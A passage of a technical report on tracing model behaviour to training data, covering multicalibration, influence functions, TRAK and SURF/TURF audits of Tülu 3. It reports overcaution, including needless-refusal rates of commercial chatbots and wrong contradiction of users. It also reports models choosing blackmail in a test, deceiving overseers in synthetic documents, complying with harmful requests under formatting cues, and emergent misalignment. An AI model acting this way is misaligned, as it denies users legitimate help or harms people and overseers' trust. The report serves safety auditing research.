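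*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced multicalibration, which is stricter than multiaccuracy. Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk of illness for half of a subgroup of 100 patients and a 50% risk for the other half, but the true rates are the other way round. The average prediction, 30%, matches the subgroup's true rate, so the model satisfies multiaccuracy on this subgroup. It fails multicalibration, which also requires that about 10% of the patients given a 10% risk are ill.

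Neither property guarantees equal error rates. If half the members of a subgroup are ill and nothing in the data distinguishes them from the healthy half, predicting a 50% chance of illness for each member is calibrated, but any yes-or-no diagnosis will be wrong about half the time.

To find violations, Kim and colleagues train a simple model to predict the original model's errors from the input. If it succeeds by more than α, they adjust the predictions and repeat, in theory with fresh data each time. They tried this on a classifier that predicted gender from photographs of faces, using 855 images and no labels for race or skin colour. The error rate for dark-skinned women fell from 39.8% to 12.5%, although the test set contained only about 89 of them. The rate for men rose from 0.4% to 1.8%.

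Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that multicalibration is as hard as weak agnostic learning in the worst case. Multicalibration can also require more data than ordinary calibration. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) shows that when the number of subgroups can grow as the permitted error shrinks, halving that error takes about eight times as many examples, compared with four times for ordinary calibration.

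*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich et al., 2025) reports that developers often struggle to define the subgroups. The program it describes, which Meta uses on hundreds of models, needs only a list of features and uses decision trees to find regions where the predictions are off. It improved a standard measure of prediction error for 88.7% of more than 120 models, but it protects only subgroups that those features can describe.

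Multicalibration also does not show which cue is genuine. In the card example, a model that assigns "yes" a probability equal to its observed frequency for each combination of shape and colour would be perfectly calibrated on every subgroup those cues can define. When the two cues disagree, colour is right 65% of the time, so the model's more likely answer always follows colour. In world A, if a third workshop painted only 10% of its cards to match their labels, the model's accuracy would fall from 85% to 10% on those cards.

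## Which training examples cause a behavior

The searches described so far find the examples on which a model fails, but not the training examples that cause the failures. The direct test is to retrain the model without a suspect subgroup, but retraining takes so much compute that most methods only estimate the result.

### The effect of a subgroup

Suppose developers train a chatbot on a dataset *D* and measure how often it agrees to write scam emails. They then remove a subgroup *S*, retrain in the same way and measure again. The subgroup's effect is the difference between the two rates:

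effect(S) = rate after training on D − rate after training on D without S

If a model shows the behavior 40% of the time when trained with the subgroup and 25% of the time when trained without it, the subgroup's effect is 15 percentage points. Two training runs on the same data can produce slightly different models, so measuring a small effect takes several runs with the subgroup and several without it.

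Removing one subgroup at a time can make two harmful subgroups look harmless. Imagine that the dataset contains scam emails from a web forum and more scam emails from a collection of crime novels, and that either source is enough to teach the behavior:

| Training data includes | Rate of the behavior |
|---|---|
| Forum and novels | 40% |
| Novels only | 40% |
| Forum only | 40% |
| Neither | 2% |

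Removing either source alone has no effect, but removing both lowers the rate by 38 points. Individual effects can also overstate the combined effect. If the chatbot learned the behavior only when the data contained both sources, removing either one would lower the rate by 38 points, and the two effects would add up to 76 points, which is more than the rate itself.

The Shapley value, from game theory, deals with this by averaging a subgroup's effect over every order in which the subgroups could be added. In the table, the forum emails add 38 points if they come first and nothing if they come second, so their Shapley value is 19 points, as is that of the novels. But with 20 subgroups, an exact calculation requires a model for each of about a million combinations. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) says such methods require too much computation to be practical, even for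 small models. The usual shortcut is to score every example separately and take those with the highest scores, but *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* points out that this ignores interactions between examples.

### A direct test on pretraining data

*Alignment Pretraining* ran the full comparison to test whether training on text about AI systems that deceive people or seek power makes models more likely to do the same. The study trained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable connection strengths in a network), on about 550 billion tokens of text.

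One model trained on ordinary web text. For another, the researchers removed most text about AI using a blocklist. The other two trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced a high-stakes choice. In one set of documents the AI took the misaligned action, such as deceiving its overseers, and in the other it took the aligned one.

The test had 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. Some questions came from articles about AI safety and others from a textbook. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option before any post-training.

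| Training data | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% |

By the definition above, the ordinary text about AI had an effect of 14 points on the article questions and 18 on the textbook questions. But the blocklist flagged 9.3% of the pretraining documents, so it probably also removed a lot of text other than stories of AI misconduct. Adding aligned examples made a larger difference than removing text. These synthetic documents described situations like those in the article questions, which may have made that test easier. But the rate fell just as sharply on the textbook questions, for which the researchers had written no documents.

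All four models then went through the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with aligned examples chose the misaligned option on 9% of the article questions, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model with misaligned examples also did better than the one trained on ordinary text, even though those examples had made misaligned choices more common before post-training. Each version took about 20,000 processor-hours, and the researchers trained each only once.

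OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, used the same synthetic documents on a model the size of o4-mini, its reasoning model. After ordinary pretraining, one copy was trained on 340 million tokens of aligned examples, another on the same number of tokens of misaligned examples, and a third on neither. All three then learned mathematics, coding and reasoning through reinforcement learning (training by rewards), without any safety training.

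On the two-option questions, the three copies ranked in the expected order, with smaller differences. The copies with aligned and misaligned examples scored about the same on five of the seven tests of chat behavior. The copy with misaligned examples did better on one of the remaining tests and worse on the other. All three copies had similar average scores on tests in which they acted as agents, such as impossible coding tasks that tempt a model to cheat.

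The type of test probably explains OpenAI's weaker effect better than the late addition of the documents does. In *Alignment Pretraining*, adding aligned examples only in the last 1% of training before post-training worked almost as well as including them throughout, with misalignment rates of 15.2% and 13.2% after post-training. OpenAI tested whether the model refrained from cheating on a coding task, which is much further from what the documents taught than choosing the aligned option in a short story about an AI. OpenAI also suggests that 340 million tokens may have been too few.

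### Influence functions

An influence function estimates, from a single trained model, how a behavior would change if training gave one example slightly more weight. Kowal and colleagues write the influence of a training example *z* as:

I(z) = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here φ is the behavior expressed as a number, such as the probability of a certain answer, and L(z) is the model's loss on the example z. ∇ is the gradient, which lists how fast a quantity changes as each parameter changes. H, the Hessian, describes how the gradient of the average training loss changes around the trained model. Multiplying by the inverse of H converts the example's gradient into the shift it would cause in the final trained parameters.

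For example, a model with one parameter, θ, is trained on the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10. Its loss on each number z is ½(z − θ)², so training sets θ to their average, 4. If the behavior φ is θ, then ∇φ is 1. H is also 1, and the loss gradient for 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, so the influence of 10 is 6. Removing 10 lowers its weight from ¼ to 0, so the formula predicts that θ will fall by 6 × ¼ = 1.5. It actually falls by 2, to the average of 1, 2 and 3.

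The estimate is less accurate for a group. For removing both 3 and 10, the estimated change in θ is +0.25 − 1.5 = −1.25. The remaining numbers average 1.5, so the actual change is −2.5. The estimate has the right sign but is half the actual size, because removing both numbers removes half the data.

In a language model, H would have billions of rows and columns, so researchers use approximations such as EK-FAC, which handles each layer separately. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies that found influence functions fragile and inaccurate in large networks.

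### TRAK

TRAK avoids the full Hessian by treating the trained network as if it were a simple linear model. Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues, in *Improving Subgroup Robustness via Data Selection*, describe the calculation:

1. Train a model on the whole dataset.
2. For each training and test example, calculate the gradient of the model's output. Shrink this long list to a much shorter one, *g*, by multiplying it by a random matrix.
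3. Calculate the score of training example *i* for test example *z* with the formula below.
4. Repeat with other trained models and average the scores. Jain and colleagues used 100 models.

τᵢ = g(z)ᵀ (Σⱼ g(zⱼ)g(zⱼ)ᵀ)⁻¹ g(zᵢ) · (1 − pᵢ)

A training example scores high if it and the test example push the parameters in the same direction. The inverted sum runs over the whole training set and lowers the scores of examples that resemble many others. The last factor, in which *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gives to the right answer, lowers the scores of examples the model has already learned well.

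These two reductions can hide a redundant subgroup. If 50 documents push the parameters in exactly the same direction and no others do, each gets a fiftieth of the score that one would get alone. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a language model on invented facts, so they knew which documents the model had learned each one from. When each fact appeared in one document, TRAK ranked that document first about 90% of the time. When each fact appeared in 50 documents, fewer than 10% of those documents were in TRAK's top 50. For EK-FAC, the corresponding figures were 70% and 45%.

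TRAK found almost none of the relevant documents once the data included irrelevant ones worded like the test questions. An ordinary keyword search did well throughout, because the invented facts contained distinctive words. Yu and colleagues attributed part of the problem to the discount for well-learned words, which are sometimes the words that state the fact. Removing the discount and counting only the highest-scoring words in each document raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points across several methods. In a separate test that used retraining, removing the discount alone improved the results of TRAK, EK-FAC and a simpler gradient method.

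The Linear Datamodeling Score measures how well such estimates match the results of retraining. Researchers retrain a model on many subsets of the data and check how well the estimates predict the order of the results. This takes so much compute that *GRASP* (2026), which introduces a method for pretraining data, reports the test only on models with 50 million parameters.

### Comparing activations

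Other methods compare activations, the numbers a network computes in its inner layers while it processes a text. Kowal and colleagues show how to derive two of these methods from influence functions:

1. Represent the behavior by a direction *v* in the space of activations, for example one that tracks how malicious an answer is. Using this direction in the influence formula, in place of the loss on one test answer, gives Concept Influence.
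2. Ignore the Hessian and the details of how parameters affect activations. What remains is roughly how strongly the training example would push the activations along *v*.
3. Estimate this push by comparing the activations for the training answer with those for the model's own answer to the same prompt. This is Projection Difference.
4. Leave out the model's own answer. This is Vector Filter, which simply measures how far the training answer's activations lie along *v*.

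If a training answer scores 3 for malice and the model's own answer to that prompt scores 2.9, Vector Filter gives the example a high score of 3. Projection Difference gives it only 0.1, because the model already answers in nearly the same way and has little to learn from the example.

For 1,000 training examples, Vector Filter took 57 seconds and Projection Difference took 142 seconds. Concept Influence and ordinary influence functions each took nearly 20 minutes, not counting the time to approximate the Hessian. The two fast methods need only the model from before fine-tuning, so developers can also use them to anticipate how a dataset will affect the model.

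### From ranked examples to a subgroup

D3M, the method behind the experiment with "young" and "old" faces described at the start of this report, uses TRAK to find the training examples that most harm the worst-off groups. For each training example, it averages the TRAK scores over the test examples in each group. It then combines the groups, giving more weight to those with a higher loss:

Aᵢ = Σ_g exp(ℓ_g) · τ(g)ᵢ / Σ_g exp(ℓ_g)

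Here ℓ_g is the average loss in group *g*, and τ(g)ᵢ is the example's average score for that group. If two groups have losses of 0.2 and 1.2, their weights are 0.27 and 0.73. A photograph that helps the first group by 1 and harms the second by 1 then scores 0.27 − 0.73 = −0.46. D3M removes every example with a negative score and retrains the classifier. In the experiment with faces, removing about 10,000 photographs was enough, while making the groups equal in size would have required removing 30,000.

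The basic method needs group labels for a small validation set, but a variant, Auto-D3M, finds the groups itself. It gives each validation photograph a list of TRAK scores, one for every training example. Photographs whose predictions depend on the same training examples have similar lists, even if they look nothing alike. For each class, Auto-D3M finds the direction in which these lists vary most (the top principal component) and splits the photographs into two groups along it. It then runs D3M with these groups as the labels.

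Retraining without the removed examples confirmed that they had been harmful. On faces, Auto-D3M raised accuracy on the worst group from 56.7% to 76.0%, about the same as D3M with group labels. When the task was recognising blond hair, it rose from 45.9% to 83.8%, compared with 90.0% with labels. On ImageNet, which had no group labels, the method separated photographs of tench (a fish) with people from those without, and photographs of cooked cauliflower from those of uncooked. Retraining also improved accuracy on the weaker groups there, though each class had only 50 test photographs.

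Auto-D3M finds groups of test examples, but it leaves the training examples it removes as a ranked list. To describe those training examples, Jain and colleagues averaged the scores of examples that shared an attribute already recorded in the dataset, such as gray hair. Auditing a dataset without such records requires another way to group the training examples.

Kowal and colleagues grouped examples with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's activations into many features, each active on only some texts. Many features have a recognisable meaning, such as conspiracy theories or legal terms. Adding up the influence of all the examples that activate such a feature gives a score for that subgroup, which the feature's meaning already describes.

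### Retraining on the most influential examples

The main tests of Concept Influence concern emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly on other subjects. Kowal and colleagues used four datasets, containing objectionable opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and faulty mathematics. Half the examples in each were harmless. They fine-tuned a model, ranked the examples with four methods, removed the highest- or lowest-ranked ones, and fine-tuned the model again on the rest. Another language model scored how "evil" the retrained models were.

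In every case, removing the highest-ranked examples made the model less evil. Training on only the top 10% to 20% could make it more evil than training on the whole dataset. Kowal and colleagues report that with insecure code, the score rose from about 1% to about 10%. Part of this increase may come from leaving out the harmless half, so it isn't clear how much the ranking within the harmful half contributed.

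Concept Influence gave the best results on all four datasets. Vector Filter did well when the training data resembled the test questions but sometimes failed completely on the faulty mathematics. The methods also ranked examples differently. Even the rankings from Concept Influence and ordinary influence functions, which share most of their calculation, had a correlation of only 0.37 to 0.45 on most datasets. Removing whole features instead of individual examples also changed the model's behavior, and Concept Influence again had a stronger effect than influence functions.

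The methods ranked differently on OpenAssistant, a real collection of human-written conversations, of which 2% to 3% are toxic. Training on all of it raised a model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that Vector Filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8, the best result of any method.

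In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) avoided the complication of harmless examples by using only bad ones. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on 5,900 examples of wrong career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to 44 unrelated or loosely related questions were misaligned. They ranked the examples with EK-FAC, removed a fifth of them and retrained the model 12 times for each condition, varying the random starting values and the order of the data.

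Removing a random fifth of the training data barely changed the misalignment rate. Removing the most influential fifth lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. These results confirmed the ranking, but the 80% left after removing the "worst" examples was still nearly as harmful as the full set. In a further test, a model was trained separately on each tenth of the ranked data. The most influential tenth produced a misalignment rate about 20 percentage points higher than a random tenth, and the least influential about 20 points lower.

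Influence also depended on the model. Influence scores from two training runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, most correlations were 0.3 to 0.6 for advice about cars, and some were negative for career and education advice. Filtering Olmo's data worked better with its own scores than with scores from other models. Paulo and colleagues couldn't explain what made an example influential. Overconfident and plainly wrong advice tended to score higher, but filtering by a language model's ratings of such qualities had less effect than filtering by influence.

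### A harmful behavior that nobody planted

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, from April 2026, studied a behavior that arose by accident in Olmo 2. Before training on preference data, the model refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. Afterwards it still refused the plain request, but when the user added "no more than 50 words", it complied in 95% of attempts. Similar formatting instructions had the same effect on other harmful requests.

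The researchers collected 150 such prompts that the model refused before the preference training and complied with after it. For each prompt, they subtracted the activations for the refusal from those for the harmful answer, and they averaged these differences across prompts into a single direction, called a probe. They did the same subtraction with the preferred and rejected answers in each of the 378,000 training pairs, and ranked the pairs by how closely the resulting direction matched the probe.

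At the top of the list were pairs in which the preferred answer complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected answer refused. GPT-4o had chosen the preferred answers by grading several models' responses, so these pairs look like grading mistakes. To check whether they caused the behavior, the researchers changed the data and repeated the preference training:

| Change to the data | Fall in the rate of harmful answers |
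|---|---|
| Remove the top 30,000 pairs | 63% |
| Swap the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove all pairs with answers from four of the 20 source models | 84% |

The figures come from 120 prompts not used to build the probe. Removing the top pairs had no noticeable effect on mathematics or instruction following, while swapping them slightly lowered the mathematics score. The last row changes much more of the data than the others do. If the pairs drew evenly on all 20 source models, removing four models would eliminate about 37% of the data, while the top 30,000 pairs make up 8%.

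Goodfire compared the probe with a gradient-based method and with a language model that rated how toxic each answer was. The probe gave the largest improvement when Goodfire removed 30,000 pairs, but the other two methods did better when the fewest pairs were removed. The probe cost about $30 to run, compared with $320 and $500 for the other two. Four versions of the rankings each traced the behavior to a different set of four source models, so the retraining results support removing certain data but don't show which set of models caused the behavior.

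The probe can be used only after someone has noticed the behavior. Goodfire also tried clustering ordinary prompts and training pairs by the similarity of their directions, without choosing a behavior in advance. Some clusters showed that the model had become more willing to comply with harmful requests. The researchers don't claim that this clustering would have led them to the role of formatting instructions.

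### When removing the suspects changes little

Li and colleagues mixed harmful examples into ordinary data and measured what share of each method's top 100 examples were harmful. On one model, the share was 99.6% for their own method, which combines activations with their gradients, and 5.6% for influence functions. They did not test what happened after removing the planted examples, so the results don't show whether the methods find the examples that influence the model.

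In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee tested both methods. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless ones. For each method, they then removed the 6,000 examples it ranked highest and retrained.

| Method | Bad examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random choice | 3,019 | 13.9% |
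| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Activations | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 5,837 | 0.0% |

The activation method removed fewer bad examples than EK-FAC but resulted in half the rate of misaligned answers. The judge did best because the bad advice was easy to recognise. In the career advice study, where every example was bad, a harmfulness classifier was much less useful than EK-FAC.

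Rosser and Lee then applied these methods to seven behaviors that Olmo 3 shows after ordinary post-training, such as telling users that their feelings are valid. They used a small version of the training, with 25,000 examples. For most of the behaviors, removing the 10% or 25% of examples ranked highest reduced the behavior no more than removing the same number at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained phrases like "your feelings are valid", yet removing 10% of the data didn't make the model use them less. Filtering did clearly reduce refusals of harmful requests.

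Most of these behaviors also appeared in a model fine-tuned only on coding problems. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had learned them before fine-tuning, and that almost any training as an assistant brings them out. If so, the examples they removed were not the cause, and the ranking methods had no small responsible subgroup to find.

A 2026 research update from Google DeepMind shows that a subgroup can matter even when removing it has no effect. The researchers fine-tuned a Gemini model on 10,000 prompts with answers written by a more advanced Gemini model. The resulting model tended to doubt that the year was 2026 and to choose blackmail in a contrived test scenario. Both tendencies were much weaker when the answers came from Olmo's training data instead.

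The researchers then changed only some of the answers. For the 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date, replacing Gemini's answers with Olmo's removed the confusion about the year. Dropping those prompts had almost no effect. Replacing or dropping the 540 role-play prompts gave the same pattern for blackmail. When examples of a behavior are dropped, the model seems to learn it from the remaining Gemini answers, whereas the replacements teach the model something different.

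The blackmail results resemble the case with two sources of scam emails. Starting from Olmo's answers, the researchers could make blackmail more common by adding Gemini's answers to any of several small groups of prompts. One group contained only 89 of the 10,000 prompts, all of which Gemini or Olmo had refused.

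## Accidental cues in the data used to train chatbots

The research institute Ai2 built the open chatbot Tülu 3 on Meta's Llama 3.1. Tülu 3's post-training used about 930,000 example answers from 19 datasets, according to *DynamixSFT* (2025). One dataset teaches coding, another teaches the model to contradict users who are wrong, and a tiny one teaches it who made it. Each also has accidental patterns, such as a frequently used word or a particular question format. Murray and colleagues argue that models learn to use these patterns as cues for how to behave. They call this "chunky post-training", after the separate chunks of data.

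When asked whether 5+8=13, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 said the sum was wrong, then gave 5+8=13 as the correct answer. The model can evidently add the two numbers, but something about the question triggered a habit of correcting the user. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) describes a similar split in how language models treat politically sensitive questions. One model, Yi, distinguished political content internally but never censored its answers. The paper argues that, in the cases it covers, post-training mainly taught models when to apply a behavior and left their knowledge intact.

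In a classic spurious correlation, such as the one between cows and grass, everyone agrees on the right cue. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied a case of this kind in language in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*. They fine-tuned Olmo 2 models on facts, using a different sentence pattern for each subject area. The largest model scored 0.94 on prompts with the pattern it had learned for that subject, but 0.40 on prompts with another subject's pattern. When they kept the familiar pattern but replaced key words with their opposites, the model still scored 0.93, so it relied more on the pattern than on the meaning. Such errors are easy to score because the correct answer, such as that Paris is in France, doesn't depend on how the question is phrased.

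It's hard to say exactly when a chatbot should contradict a user, refuse a request or write code. Murray and colleagues point out that post-training data shows that a behavior should sometimes occur but rarely shows when it shouldn't. So before an auditor can count wrong answers, someone has to write down when the behavior is appropriate.

### SURF: searching for misplaced behavior

SURF (Surfacing Unintended Response Failures) starts from a rubric, which describes a behavior such as telling users they are wrong when they are right. It then looks for prompts that bring out the behavior where it doesn't belong. SURF only has to send prompts and read the answers, so it works on commercial chatbots.

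The search uses attributes, which are short descriptions of a prompt, such as "The query is in Russian". Murray and colleagues had a language model extract them from Tülu 3's training prompts. A run works as follows:

1. Draw up to five attributes at random and have a language model write a prompt that fits all of them. Do this about 360 times.
2. Send the prompts to the target model. A language model acting as judge scores each answer from 0 to 100 against the rubric, with scores above 70 reserved for clear failures.
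3. Add the results to a list of the highest-scoring prompts found so far, and drop the lowest-scoring ones.
4. Give each attribute a weight based on the list, and use these weights when drawing attributes for the next round.
5. Repeat until the scores stop rising, which usually takes 5 to 15 rounds.

The weight of an attribute *a* is:

w(a) = Σⱼ sⱼ · 1[a ∈ Aⱼ]

The sum runs over the prompts on the list. sⱼ is the score of prompt *j*, Aⱼ is the set of attributes behind that prompt, and the last factor is 1 if *a* is in that set and 0 if it isn't. Suppose the list holds three prompts: one about an invention, in a single short sentence, that scored 90; one about an invention, in formal language, that scored 80; and one about France, also in formal language, that scored 40. "Invention" then has a weight of 170, "formal" 120, "short" 90 and "France" 40. These add up to 420, so the next draw has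 about a 40% chance of picking "invention" and about a 10% chance of picking "France".

An attribute that appears in none of the listed prompts has a weight of zero, so the search doesn't return to it. The first round can try at most 1,800 attributes, and a run may quickly settle on one kind of failure and miss the rest. Murray and colleagues usually run 15 searches in parallel because different runs settle on different kinds of failure.

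The judge has instructions to favor surprising answers and realistic prompts, and to give low scores to nonsensical ones. On the rubric for wrongly contradicting users, an answer that expressed some doubts about a user's Soviet pamphlets scored 31. Another answer scored 91 because the model was asked whether it remembered an article of China's Veterans' Law and called the question "a fabricated jailbreak attempt".

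### Results for models from late 2025

Murray and colleagues ran SURF on six commercial models and Tülu 3, with five rubrics. "Ignoring needs" in the table means focusing on a task and overlooking something more important, such as the user's distress. Each figure is the percentage of 75 prompts, taken from the end of the search, that produced a real violation.

| Model | Needless refusal | Wrong contradiction | Ignoring needs | Needless code | Misplaced mathematics |
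|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 52 | 12 | 28 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 39 | 91 | 15 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 9 | 39 | 32 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 100 | 23 | 63 | 0 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 | 13 | 12 | 88 | 12 | 8 |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 100 | 13 | 60 | 4 | 24 |
| Tülu 3 | 97 | 85 | 100 | 47 | 13 |

The search keeps the prompts that score worst, so these figures don't show how often the models fail in ordinary use. A value of 100 means SURF filled its list with failures. A low value may mean the model is sound or the search went badly. Tülu 3 has the highest figure in three columns, perhaps partly because the attributes came from its own training prompts.

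Many failures involved ordinary requests. Sonnet 4.5 refused to help with a PHP function for buying vouchers and warned of unauthorised access to financial data. GPT-5.1 turned a few sentences about what to do in different kinds of weather into a Python program. Opus 4.5 treated a message about a child locked in a room as a riddle whose answer was a donkey.

To check that these weren't flukes, the researchers took the top 45 prompts from each of nine searches, reworded each one 20 times and sampled 100 answers per version. Outside mathematics, the average failure rate was generally tens of percent, and rewording lowered it only slightly. Haiku 4.5 rejected most of a grid of correct small sums, though it tended to accept those in which the two numbers were equal or the first was double the second.

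The tests mostly ran the models without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places before every conversation. When Murray and colleagues added the system prompts Anthropic publishes for its Claude models, SURF found far fewer failures, and those failures were harder to reproduce. People who use Claude through Anthropic's app would therefore probably have seen fewer of these failures than developers who used it without a system prompt.

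### TURF: from a failure to its data

None of the commercial developers in the table publishes its training data, so Murray and colleagues looked for causes in Tülu 3. Their tool, TURF (Tracing Unintended Responses via Features), first processes the whole set of example answers. A language model writes ten attributes for every prompt and ten for every answer, and another model computes an embedding of each attribute. K-means then groups the more than nine million prompt attributes into 25,000 clusters, so that similar attributes, such as "informal tone" and "casual register", end up together.

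Given a prompt and a faulty answer, TURF does the following:

1. One language model describes the answer in ten attributes without seeing the rubric. Another, which does see it, picks the three attributes most responsible for the failure.
2. For each of these, TURF finds the 1,000 most similar answer attributes in the training data.
3. It looks up the prompts that go with those answers and counts how often each prompt cluster occurs.
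4. It writes ten attributes for the faulty exchange's own prompt, matches each to its nearest cluster and returns the one with the highest count.

Step 1 uses two models because a single model that saw both the answer and the rubric tended to write things like "didn't follow instructions", which is true but useless for finding similar answers.

SURF had shown that Tülu 3 sometimes wrote code nobody had asked for when a prompt used formal vocabulary. TURF matched the unwanted code to 1,000 training answers with extensive code, and 831 of those were in the cluster for highly formal and elaborate prompts. The word "elucidate" shows the source of the link, since 85% of its roughly 2,000 uses in the training data are in one coding dataset, CodeAlpaca. That dataset has 107,000 examples, less than 12% of the total, according to the sizes in *DynamixSFT*. As a result, a question about language that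 contains "elucidate" can get a program in reply. *Nile-Chat* (2025), a paper on Egyptian language models, describes CodeAlpaca as coding instructions generated by GPT-4 models, which may explain the stilted wording.

The comparison with the dataset's size matters because TURF's count alone has no baseline. If 80% of training prompts were formal, a count of 831 would mean little. The count also depends on how many relevant examples exist. Tülu 3 sometimes names Ai2 as the creator of other companies' models, and TURF traced this to prompts about who made an AI model. The count was only 212, but the data contains just 220 prompts about the model's identity, so the search had found nearly all of them.

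Unlike the attribution methods in the previous section, TURF doesn't use the trained model's gradients or activations. It finds training answers that resemble the failure, but this resemblance doesn't prove that they caused it. It also always returns some feature of the prompt, even if the data changed the model's behavior regardless of the prompt.

### Cues that lower test scores

An accidental cue can make a model look worse at a subject than it is. NuminaMath, one of Tülu 3's mathematics datasets, makes up 6.8% of the example answers. LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, appears in 23% of NuminaMath's prompts but in only 0.07% of those in the other mathematics datasets. SymPy, a Python tool for algebra, is used in 65% of NuminaMath's answers. Tülu 3 has no access to SymPy, but it learned to write the code anyway and invent the output.

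Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to questions from another mathematics dataset without changing their meaning. Tülu 3's use of SymPy rose by 50%, and its accuracy fell because the results it invented were often wrong. Later training with rewards for correct mathematics had not removed this behavior.

A different cue made the model stop reasoning. Tülu 3's data includes tasks in which the model extracts a fact from a passage. These tasks use phrases such as "You will be shown" and "Context:", and ask for a short reply such as "YES" or "NO". The researchers rewrote 1,500 logic questions from BIG-Bench, a large collection of language model tests, in this layout, but without asking for short replies. Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter on average, often a single word, and its accuracy dropped by 14%. The length and accuracy of answers from Qwen2-7B, a model from another developer, hardly changed,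 so the new layout didn't simply make the questions harder. However, the two models differ in more than their post-training data.

Some accidental cues can be found without a special tool. Tülu 3 refused harmless questions about the iPhone 13, and a keyword search found several training examples in which the response declines to give technical details of that phone. In other cases, the training data is plainly bad. For some simple questions, Tülu 3 responded with fiction about 8% of the time. One training prompt asks how to get a child interested in reading, and the answer is a short story about a boy called Alex.

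### Retraining to test the cause

Murray and colleagues confirmed two of their explanations by changing the data and retraining. The more important one concerns CoCoNot, a dataset of about 11,000 prompts that teach the model to push back. About 250 of them ask when someone invented something he didn't, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the answer corrects the mistake. After this training, Tülu 3 also wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

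The researchers trained models with different numbers of these corrections and different numbers of similar questions about true inventions, answered normally. Removing corrections or adding normal answers made the models deny fewer true inventions, and every model still rejected more than 90% of the false ones. The 250 examples are therefore a responsible subgroup, although they make up less than 0.03% of the data. A filter that looks for bad answers would keep all of them because every answer in them is correct.

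The questions about inventions weren't the only cause. Leaving out the CoCoNot dataset while varying the number of invention examples lowered the overall rate of denials, so the dataset's other examples had also made the model more likely to contradict people. An auditor who examined only the questions about inventions would have missed their effect.

Models can reject true statements for other reasons too. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, tested methods for helping language models notice false assumptions in questions. Methods that did better on questions with false assumptions nearly always did worse on questions with true ones. When Gemini 3 Flash checked assumptions about cancer without any documents, it rejected 93 of 100 false ones but accepted only 38 of 116 true ones. Wang and colleagues attribute this to weak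 fact-checking, with models rejecting whatever they can't confirm. Most of the methods work through prompts rather than training data, so the study doesn't replicate the CoCoNot result, but it does suggest that developers who repair the data should test true and false claims separately. Only about 13% of a sample of 100 real user questions contained a false assumption, so a model that contradicts users too readily will mostly contradict people who are right.

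The other retraining test concerned a harmless habit of Tülu 3, which often ends its solutions to two-part mathematics problems with "I hope it is correct". More than 100,000 training examples show the pattern, and the phrase appears in the answers to 93% of prompts with parts numbered 1 and 2. When the researchers deleted the phrase from the training answers, the retrained model never used it. When they mixed answers with and without the phrase, how often the model used it varied with the proportion of answers that contained it.

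*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) had already found the same link without starting from a failure. It used a sparse autoencoder to list features of the prompts and answers in 10,000 of Tülu 3's training examples, then searched for pairs that occurred together unusually often. Mathematics, lists and LaTeX in prompts went with "hope" in answers. Tests on the trained model confirmed that it had learned the phrase, which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's own chatbot version of the same base model, never used. The phrase also appeared in answers to coding problems that had several parts and a named character, so the cue had spread beyond mathematics. This kind of search can alert developers to a problem before release, whereas TURF can only be used after a failure has been found.

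### Rewards, conversations and features without a name

TURF searches only the example answers, but Tülu 3 was then trained on preference data and on rewards for answers that a program could check. *Tulu 3* (2024) lists a published copy of the model after each stage, so Murray and colleagues could follow several cues through training. One was a prompt in Malay or Indonesian, which led to much shorter answers than the same question in English. The later stages strengthened some cues and weakened others but did not remove them, and the researchers found no way to predict which would happen. Larger versions of Tülu 3, with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, also learned the cues, though the smallest version followed them most consistently.

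Rewards can also make a model depend much more on a cue. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model to answer multiple-choice questions as either "Alice" or "Bob". Each question carried the tag A or B. Alice answered questions with tag A and refused those with tag B, while Bob did the reverse. The model chose each name about half the time. The researchers then rewarded correct answers to questions with tag A. Accuracy on these questions rose from 40% to 63%, but accuracy on the same questions with tag B fell from 40% to zero because the model now always answered as Alice.

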